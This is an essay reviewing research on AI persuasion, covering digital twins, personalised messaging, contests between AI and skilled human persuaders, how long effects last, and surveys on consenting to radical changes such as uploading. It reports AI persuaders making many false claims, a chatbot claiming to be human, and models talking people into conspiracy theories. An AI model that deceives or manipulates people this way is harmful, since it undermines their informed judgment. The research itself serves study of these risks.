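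Some facts about people are also much easier to infer than others. According to *Large language models predict cognition and education*, language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 could predict the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. But writing any essay takes cognitive ability, while people seldom write anything that shows whether they would abandon their present life for a new one.

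### Simulated people

Psychologists have also tried to predict single choices, which is closer to what a persuader needs. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by training a language model on about ten million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two gambles, and Centaur predicts the next choice from the earlier ones. *Centaur* (2024), a preprint, reports that the system beat the established models in every comparison. *Nature* published a version in 2025.

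Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to becoming a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur contains no proposed mechanism for how people think, and the same method could fit data about behaviour that has nothing to do with human minds. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a persuader might not need an explanation, just as the shop can use the green button without knowing why it sells more. The lack of a mechanism would matter more for an offer that nobody has made before, because past choices would be a poor guide to how people would respond.

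Other researchers have tried to copy particular people. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person would. On a standard social survey, the copies matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook it. For example, if people repeat 80 out of 100 answers, a copy with this score matches 68 out of 100. Investors have since put $100 million into Simile, a company based on this work.

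In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They made a "digital twin" of each of 1,784 people by giving a language model the person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then compared the people's answers with their twins' in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Across people, the correlation between their answers and their twins' averaged 0.20. Twins based on only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party, reached 0.15.

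The researchers also measured how close each twin's answer came to the person's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| What the model knew | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 |

The small difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Giving the model a summary of the answers, about a tenth as long, worked just as well as giving it all of them.

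Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation than 0.20, but they calculated it across questions for each person. If you asked two people how much they enjoy holidays, pizza, traffic jams and visits to the dentist, both would probably rank them in that order, so a model with no information about either person could predict the pattern of their answers quite well. Predicting which of the two likes pizza more requires information about them. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, which is more relevant to a persuader choosing different messages for different people.

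The twins were also too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The twins also knew more and reasoned better than the people they were meant to imitate. They were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people with strong political views, who might be among the hardest to persuade. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1, which was used for the main results. Twins based on Centaur did worse, perhaps because it was built on a weaker language model.

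These results show that survey answers and a language model are not enough to reproduce a person. They undermine the assumption that a model will know people well simply because it has a lot of data about them, but they don't show how much a better system could learn from ten years of someone's private messages.

### Why averages are easier to predict

A crowd's average response is much easier to predict than any one member's. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so a guess about one unseen man will often be off by that much. The average height of 1,000 randomly chosen men usually falls within half a centimetre of the national average, because the tall and short men cancel out. Similarly, researchers can estimate the average grades of a group of children well even if they can't predict any one child's.

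Language models are fairly good at predicting average results. In a 2024 paper, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 US survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was about as high for results that were unpublished when the model was trained. Part of this success probably came from predicting which kinds of experiment produce large effects, which is easier than ranking similar messages within one experiment.

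Averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person, and digital twins share many of their errors because they all come from the same model. In the mega-study, the twins' average answer to a question typically differed from the people's average by about a third of a standard deviation. A researcher could have done about as well by asking ten people. Language models also tend to predict the direction of an experiment's effect correctly but overestimate its size. Some of their correct predictions may come from descriptions of the experiments in their training data. The twins showed a strong tendency to stick with a default option in a famous experiment, but not in a new one designed to test the same tendency.

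A political campaign can do a lot with good predictions of how people respond on average, because it needs only a majority and can use whichever message works best overall. Such predictions are much less useful for persuading nearly everyone, because the people who still refuse after hearing the best general message are the ones it didn't suit.

### What trial and error has found

Persuaders can also learn what works on average by trying different methods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults that randomly assigned the AI one of eight instructions for each conversation about a political issue. Some instructions came from established psychological theories of persuasion. One was to use deep canvassing, the method that had reduced prejudice in Miami, and another was to use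 moral reframing, which means presenting a proposal in terms of the listener's own moral values. Both did worse than simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could. The best instruction was to provide plenty of facts.

The models may have carried out these methods badly, since deep canvassing depends partly on the canvasser having personal experiences to share. But human persuaders didn't gain much from such methods in text conversations either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the people who had competed against AI said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied on stories, the other person's values or careful listening rather than facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

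For the trial-and-error method, the 2025 team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This does on a small scale what the simulate-and-search argument describes, although most of what the predictor learned was about people in general.

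The method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models that had received only basic training in conversation. It raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. For the most advanced commercial models, it added only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference. The experiment also restricted the choice to drafts that followed the same instruction, so a search across different strategies might do better. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no clear gain.

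In the open models, where searching helped most, it led the AI to make more factual claims, a tactic the researchers had already found effective using a simple instruction. The search did not uncover any hidden psychological weakness. A superintelligence could search through far more than 20 drafts, but so far trial and error has mainly found better versions of ordinary argument.

### Whether it helps to know the person

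People have worried about personalised persuasion since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used data from millions of Facebook users. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), an early study of AI, seemed to confirm the worry. In seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total, messages that ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles influenced them more than messages without personalisation.

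The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans each had a short online debate with either GPT-4 or another person, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

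When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81% higher than in a debate with a human who didn't have them. If half the people who debated such a human ended above some point on the agreement scale, about 64% of those who debated GPT-4 with the facts would too. Without the facts, the odds were 22% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that could easily have been chance. The facts didn't noticeably help human debaters, who had only a few minutes to use them.

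However, testing whether personalisation helps requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected difference in odds is 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%, so the experiment can't establish that the six facts helped. It still shows that GPT-4 with the facts beat human opponents.

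The British experiments of 2025 tested personalisation on a much larger scale and in three ways. The researchers gave the AI the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, or used all of this information to choose among its drafts. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, roughly a twentieth of the nine or so points by which an average conversation moved opinions. None of the methods added more than one point.

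| | British conversations | American debates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Nearly 77,000 | 900 |
| What the participant did | Discussed their own opinion | Argued a side chosen at random |
| Length of the AI's messages | No tight limit | One or two sentences at each stage |
| What the AI knew | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes nine further facts | Six facts |
| Gain from personalisation | 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) | 49% higher odds (−3% to +128%) |

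After the correction, these results no longer conflict. The American interval is so wide that it includes a small benefit like the British one. If personalisation did help more in the debates, the length of the messages may explain why. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's personalised and ordinary arguments, and guessed that it had chosen different points to raise. If an AI can write only two sentences about uniforms, knowing that a parent is short of money helps it choose to mention the cost, which it would mention anyway if it had room for twenty points.

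Making many points could therefore substitute for knowing the person. Suppose each point has a 5% chance of convincing a particular listener. Ten points then have a 40% chance of including at least one that does, and forty have an 87% chance. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why conversations with more factual claims are more persuasive. Their data can't rule out others, such as listeners taking a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

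The British comparison also understates what an AI gains from learning about someone, because even the version without personalisation could read and respond to the person's replies. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested that personalisation might help more in a conversation than in a single message. The small benefit found in 2025 may mean that a few minutes of conversation already give an AI most of what it would learn from a short profile.

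No experiment has tested an AI that has known someone for years. Experiments have given AIs information such as a person's opinion, a paragraph of their reasons and nine facts about them, which is closer to what a pollster has than to what a wife knows about her husband. If a candidate could read all of a voter's messages before spending fifteen minutes alone with him, she could bring up his worries before he did, and he might go home thinking she was the only politician who understood him. The existing experiments provide little evidence of how well an AI could do this.

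### What perfect knowledge would be worth

Knowing the individual helps a persuader choose a message only if different people need different messages. Suppose that an AI has ten messages that are equally persuasive on average, but that each works better on some people than on others. Let *s* be the standard deviation of these differences in points on the agreement scale, which makes it a measure of heterogeneity. The earlier search calculation applies here too, with *s* in place of the 3 points assumed there and *r* again measuring how well the AI predicts the effects. By picking the message with the highest prediction for each person, the AI gains on average

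gain = *r* × *s* × 1.54

compared with sending everyone the same message. The 1.54 is the earlier *m*(*n*) for ten messages.

| Heterogeneity (*s*) | Gain at *r* = 0.2 | Gain at *r* = 0.8 | Gain with perfect knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 0.3 points | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 3 points | 0.9 points | 3.7 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 points | 1.5 points | 6.2 points | 7.7 points |

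If the heterogeneity in how messages affect people is 5 points, an AI that predicts these effects about as well as digital twins predict survey answers gains 1.5 points. An AI that predicts them four times as well gains 6.2 points. But if the heterogeneity is only 1 point, even perfect knowledge of every person adds just 1.5 points. Heterogeneity therefore limits how much an AI can gain from understanding individuals, and greater intelligence can't raise that limit for a fixed set of messages.

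The 0.43-point gain in the British experiments could be small because people differ little or because the AI predicted badly. If the AI had been choosing among ten messages, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the actual effects, the gain would imply a heterogeneity of about 1.4 points, and a superintelligence could gain at most about 2 points from personalisation. With a correlation of 0.05, the heterogeneity would be about 5.6 points and the maximum gain nearly 9.

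Other evidence suggests that people respond fairly similarly to political arguments. The effects of campaign advertisements hardly differed between Democrats and Republicans. In the 2026 contests, AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of 49 groups defined by traits such as age, politics and psychology, and it used much the same approach with every group. But two people of the same age and party may respond quite differently, and comparisons between groups don't reveal this.

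It is hard to measure how much a message's effect varies from person to person, because nobody can both hear the message and not hear it. Researchers can instead check whether opinions are more spread out among people who heard the message than among those who didn't. Suppose that opinions in the control group have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the message's effect has a standard deviation of 5 points and is unrelated to people's earlier opinions. The treated group's opinions would then have a standard deviation of √(25² + 5²), or about 25.5 points. Researchers would need more than 10,000 people in each group to distinguish 25.5 from 25 with any confidence. Even then, they would know only how much the effect varies, not which people the message works best on.

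An AI trying to learn from experience would have the same difficulty, because it would see what someone thinks after one message but never what she would have thought after a different one. Predicting a message's effect on one person is therefore probably harder than predicting her answer to a survey question, and 0.2 may be too high for present systems.

In most of these studies, people discussed political issues that wouldn't change their lives much. People could differ much more in what would persuade them to change their lives permanently. In *Friendship is Optimal*, the promise of a loving companion matters enormously to lonely David and not at all to Lars, who cares about his money and comforts. If an AI could choose among offers as different as these, *s* might be many times larger than for ten arguments about taxes, and knowing the person would help correspondingly more. A superintelligence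 could also write new messages for each person instead of choosing from a list, which would help most when people differ widely in what persuades them.

Winning over someone firmly opposed would still take a great deal of heterogeneity. Suppose a woman starts at 10 on the agreement scale and would agree to the change only above 50. A good general message adds 10 points, so choosing the best of ten messages for her would have to add another 30. Even with perfect predictions, that would take a heterogeneity of about 20 points. Differences that large are plausible if she objects because she would miss her sister and the AI can offer to bring the sister too. If she objects to the change itself, an AI with a perfect model of her might correctly predict that none of the ten messages will work.

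## What experiments with AI persuaders show

Personalisation has so far added less than a point to the effect of an average AI conversation, but AI systems have been persuasive without it. In the largest contest so far between AI systems and skilled human persuaders, the AI systems changed strangers' opinions in text conversations more than any of the humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the contest as a series of four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

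### Contests with skilled humans

The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, whom the researchers recruited online and paid about £12 an hour. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A computer assigned each person an AI or a human partner at random, and nobody told them which they had.

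A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. Researchers call this an active control, because the people in it do almost everything the other participants do except read the argument. Comparing the two groups therefore cancels out any effect of typing for a quarter of an hour or answering the same question twice.

The human persuaders belonged to five classes, most of which had a lot of help. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the proposals that everyone argued about. The best performers in every class except the ordinary volunteers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

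| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasive effect in points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary volunteers | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the proposals, and typically about 10,000 conversations over a career | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Tournament winners | Four rounds of competition among 1,154 people | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
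| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool for practising against the AI | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |
| AI | An instruction to argue with facts | 13.9 |

The rows come from slightly different groupings of the experiments, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough estimate of the AI's lead. In direct comparisons, the AI beat the ordinary volunteers by 8.2 points and the coached debaters by 4.1. The coaching tool showed debaters how much each of their past conversations had persuaded the listener and what the AI would have said at any point. It made them write more, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

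No individual human did better than the AI either. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders, which count the coached debaters twice, was 9.9 points. This result meets the definition of superpersuasion for one kind of task, and it fits Sam Altman's forecast that superhuman persuasion would come early. But the contests didn't include politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, and everyone was arguing by text with a stranger. A close relative, such as a sister, might be more persuasive than any of them.

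Of the people who opposed a proposal before talking with the AI, 48% supported it afterwards. That is impressive for a 14-minute conversation, although a person who starts at 45 needs to move only a few points to count as a supporter. More than half didn't change sides, even though agreeing would have had no downside for them.

### Why the AI won

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made one version wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

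The researchers think the long replies worked because they contained more checkable claims, such as the cost of a policy in another country. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Listeners rated the restricted AI nearly 12 points lower on each of two measures, the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it, but only about 7 points lower on how well it understood them.

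The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect among 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The researchers plotted the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. When they compared humans and AI at the same number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasive effect.

This explanation doesn't account for all the results, however. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The restricted AI made 12 claims but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, 12 claims should have beaten 4.6 by about 3.6 points. The debaters may have chosen their few facts better, or the AI may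 write badly when it has to be brief. The restriction also made the AI both slower and briefer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shorter messages from the tedium of waiting a minute and a half for each one.

If an AI's main advantage is that it makes more claims, greater intelligence may not help much, because the listener still has to read them all. The AI's side of a typical conversation came to about 1,800 words, which takes seven or eight minutes to read. If each doubling of the number of claims continued to add 2.6 points, an AI that made 1,000 claims instead of 37 would gain about 12 points, but its listener would have to read for more than three hours. Few people would read for that long, and the later claims would probably add less.

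The tie suggests that, with length and speed held equal, the AI systems of 2026 were about as persuasive as champion debaters. A more intelligent AI could still get better at choosing what to say. The question that matters for superpersuasion is whether a superintelligence could do far better in 55 words. These experiments can't settle that because no one has a superintelligence to test.

Another experiment fits the idea that volume matters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI model Claude with videos of people arguing for the same policies. In the first study, with 5,198 Americans, Claude and a three-minute video by a teacher each moved opinions on immigration by about 9 points when converted to a 100-point scale. In the second, Claude did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.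 The researchers had told Claude to listen, show compassion and build rapport, and in a typical conversation it wrote fewer than 300 words, about as many as the AI in the 2026 contests wrote in each reply.

Differences like these may explain why older comparisons disagree. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

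### Elections and conspiracy theories

The contests used proposals that debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. Voters' preferences between well-known candidates should be harder to change, and experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025 suggest that they are. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

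Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports larger effects outside the United States, with shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. When the researchers asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, about one in 10 in those countries had switched, compared with one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author, pointed out that people may not vote the way they say they will.

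The largest shift came in a test with about 500 people on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports an average shift of roughly 10 to 14 points, compared with about 4.5 for professional video advertisements on policy issues. Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern in human campaigns, which had more effect on ballot measures than on general elections. Scientific American reports that people who knew less about politics were also the easiest to persuade. AI seems to be better than earlier persuaders at moving opinions, but it works best on the same kinds of people and questions.

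Talking with an AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which believers often hold firmly. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which about 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained their evidence for it, and discussed it with a version of GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average. The AI could answer the specific evidence each person gave, such as a detail about how a building collapsed, which a friend or a general fact-check usually can't do.

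This is consistent with the vigilance theory, since people do revise their beliefs when given good reasons. But Costello and colleagues later found (2026) that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so their ability to persuade isn't limited to true conclusions.

### Whether the claims have to be true

The most persuasive AI systems also made many errors. In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate overall. When they told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it was among the most persuasive models, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

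The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones gave an extra benefit. An honest AI could therefore probably be about as persuasive in such conversations, as long as enough true claims supported its side.

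Listeners' reactions gave the AI little incentive to avoid false claims, though. In the 2026 contests, the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Most people can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes, but they could check the important ones if they had months to decide.

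### Bigger models and better training

The experiments of 2025 also tested whether more advanced models persuade better, using 19 language models in conversations about 707 political issues. Many people took part more than once, and Simon puts the number of individuals at more than 42,000, rather than the 77,000 in the preprint.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across all the models, persuasive effect rose by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, which gave the clearest comparison, the rise was 1.8 points. Among models that companies had refined for public use, the rise was only 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to +1.9.

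Training after that first stage made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assume were the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. That is more than the predicted gain from 100 times as much computing power.

Model size matters even less for single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reported in 2025 that the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models at least ten times smaller. Even that difference could have arisen because small models sometimes wrote incoherent or off-topic messages. Once a model can stay on topic, making it bigger seems to help little with a 200-word message.

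If the trend for conversations continued, adding another 30 points through size alone would take about 19 tenfold increases in computing power, far beyond anything engineers could build. But a superintelligence wouldn't simply be a larger GPT-4o. The trend describes models that persuade in much the same way, so we can't use it to predict how persuasive a model would be if it discovered a different way.

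The newer models in the 2026 contests had an average effect of 13.9 points, compared with 10.6 in 2025 for models told to use facts. Part of the difference may come from the debaters' choice of proposals, so better models could account for well under 3 points. The improvement was at most modest in a year when AI improved greatly at other tasks.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the best model, instruction and training. It was 15.9 points on average and 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed with the proposal. The second figure is larger partly because those people had more room to move, since someone who starts at 90 can rise only 10 points. It is still evidence that opponents can be persuaded.

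### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the true effect could easily be zero. The AI's effect was still larger, but by only 1.5 points.

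Other studies followed people for shorter periods:

| Conversations | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect still present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British policies in 2025 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | One month | 36% to 42% |
| The 2024 US election (Vanguard) | One month | About a third |
| Immigration (Chen and colleagues) | Five weeks | 57% |
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | Two months | Nearly all |
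| British policies in 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Five to ten months | 14% |

Most of the loss seems to happen early. If people kept 40% of an effect after one month and continued to lose it at the same monthly rate, only about 1% would remain after five months. But 14% remained, so a small part of the change may last much longer. The studies used different proposals and models, so this comparison is rough.

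Conspiracy beliefs may have stayed lower because the AI had addressed the evidence people relied on, and nothing in their daily lives brought it back. By contrast, people hear new arguments about taxes or immigration every week. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no fading either. A chatbot that argued for leniency lowered people's average rating of how immoral certain acts were from 7.5 to 7.1, and the average at the follow-up was 7.0. This study had few participants, so it is weaker evidence than the larger studies.

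The fading of persuasion matters less when a decision is permanent. An AI seeking consent to something like uploading would need its influence to last only until the person acted. Requiring people to confirm their consent after six months without further contact with the AI would remove most of an effect like the ones in these experiments. This rule would protect them much less if it could keep talking to them in the meantime, though no one has tested how far repeated conversations prevent the fading.

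### Donations and self-interest

The fourth experiment tested whether persuaders could get people to give money, not just change an answer on a scale. Each of 2,888 people had earned a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

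Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI raised the average gift by 21p compared with a conversation about something else, while the canvassers raised it by 7p. Most of the AI's lead came from increasing the size of gifts rather than from winning over people who didn't want to give. Its donors gave about 13p more each than the canvassers' donors, but the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

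*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI could also persuade people to take other actions, such as signing petitions. But a method's effect on attitudes didn't predict its effect on behaviour, and conversations full of information did less to change behaviour. The facts in the donation experiment may have worked because they were about what a person's own money would do.

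The canvassers' defeat might seem to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will do little better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, whose effects spread over decades, and tries to make predictions that could test this view.

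The donation result is evidence against part of this prediction, that AI would lose its advantage as soon as agreeing cost people money. Participants gave up real money, and the AI's effect was about three times that of trained canvassers. However, the canvassers were working by text, and their experience was in spoken conversation.

The donation experiment is much weaker evidence about whether an AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Many people already want to help children, so an AI that persuades them to donate may be helping them do something they wanted to do anyway. The 30p donation was also too small to hurt anybody. In a better test, the AI would try to persuade people to do something they would later regret, such as spending a large share of a month's wages on a worthless product, but no ethics committee would allow a realistic version. The romance-scam experiment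 used the right kind of persuader, but its request was harmless.

The prediction could therefore still be right, although it looks less likely than it did in 2025. Even if it is right, that wouldn't show what a superintelligence could do. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they say they don't know what comes after it. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

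They also argue that tasks that are easy to measure are usually poor copies of the work people do in real life, a criticism that applies to all these experiments. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates in the American bar exam, but that is little evidence of whether it could practise law. A paid conversation about a policy, with a rating before and after, is also easy to measure, but it leaves out the work of getting anyone to listen.

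### Getting people to talk

Chen and colleagues paid for an advertisement on Meta's social networks that offered $1 for talking with a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (about 0.9%) wrote two or more. Articles on AI persuasion sometimes report this as only 73 of 8,000 people accepting researchers' invitation to discuss politics with an AI.

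The result is less strange than the word "invited" suggests, because these people scrolled past an advertisement that many of them may not have noticed. A personal invitation from a friend or employer would surely do better. The result shows how few strangers an AI can reach by this method, but not how many would refuse if someone asked them directly.

Even if conversations with an AI change people's opinions a lot, average opinion may barely move when few people have them. If 0.9% of the people who saw an advertisement had conversations that moved them by 13.9 points, the average opinion among everyone who saw it would change by about 0.12 points. Tadepalli argues that the striking results in experiments have not appeared in real politics. Low uptake could explain this even if the experiments are sound, but campaigns have also had little time to learn how to use the technology.

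Cost comparisons also depend heavily on how much of an effect measured in a survey persists outside it. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. They assumed that the chatbot would be just as effective outside a survey, but that the videos would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest estimate from 12 experts. The median expert expected the videos to keep 14%, which would reduce their cost to about $7 per voter. The chatbot's apparent advantage therefore comes from these differing assumptions, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

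People may also resent attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to judge a planned campaign conversation about an issue they cared about. They judged it less favourably if its purpose was to persuade rather than inform, and if a chatbot rather than a human would hold it. Once a conversation starts, though, knowing that the partner is an AI seems to matter little. Chen and colleagues had Claude claim to be human in half its conversations on immigration, and it was no more persuasive in those than in the rest.

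An AI that people already use doesn't need to pay for advertising to reach them. By one estimate that Chen and colleagues cite, six leading chatbots together had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Those people started the conversations themselves, usually because they wanted help with something other than politics. An assistant that answered a question about a recipe with a list of claims about immigration would soon lose them, but one that waited until they asked how to vote would already have their attention.

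## How many people consent to a radical change, and what moves them

Nobody has offered people a change as large as uploading, so the closest evidence comes from imagined offers. The best known is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or falling in love, while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your brain. Once inside, you would believe it was all real.

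In *The Experience Machine*, the passage that introduced the idea, Nozick asked whether you would plug into such a machine for life. He expected most people to refuse because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, and because they want to be a certain sort of person. He thought someone who had spent years in a tank was neither brave nor kind, so he called plugging in "a kind of suicide".

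Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure makes a person's life go well. But surveys about the machine also show how people respond to an attractive offer that would permanently change their lives, and their answers depend heavily on how the offer is worded.

| The choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
| --- | --- |
| Leave ordinary life for Nozick's machine | 16% |
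| The same choice in a shorter version | 29% |
| Take a pill that gives similar pleasure | 53% |
| Accept a permanent place in a machine | 42% |
| The same, after all your family and friends have entered machines of their own | 68% |
| Stay in a machine you are already in, if your real life is in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| The same, if your real life is that of a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
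| Choose for a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and enjoyed that half more | 55% |
| Choose for a stranger who would be equally happy either way | 10% |

### Why the answers vary so much

The 16% comes from *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), which tested several versions of the thought experiment on first-year students. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused rejected something the story had told them to assume, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to their families.

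Philosophers treat such answers as mistakes because the story rules these problems out. In real life these worries would be sensible, and an AI would have to earn people's trust before it could remove them by saying that its machine never fails.

In a 2010 paper, Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student, reversed the question. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man in sunglasses arrives one Saturday morning and apologises for a mix-up. He tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

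De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in Nozick's machine and could leave. When the alternative was prison, 87% preferred to stay, and half preferred to stay even when they could have been millionaires outside. If people refuse to enter the machine because they value reality, most should have chosen to leave in both cases. De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are.

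The prison result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose to leave the machine for reality, but doesn't mention that reality was a prison. Leaving would also have meant losing everyone they had ever known. Only 24 students answered each version, so the 13% was three people.

Weijers tried to separate these influences. Removing distractions from Nozick's story raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger added 12 more, and saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine added another 12. Only the last change concerns the status quo alone, although choosing for someone else probably also weakens people's preference for it.

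Relationships seem to matter at least as much. A later survey, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), asked 140 Americans whether accepting a permanent place in an experience machine would be best for them, and 42% said yes. Another 101 people read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, and 68% of this group said yes. They would never meet their family and friends again whether or not they accepted, though the machine would supply improved copies.

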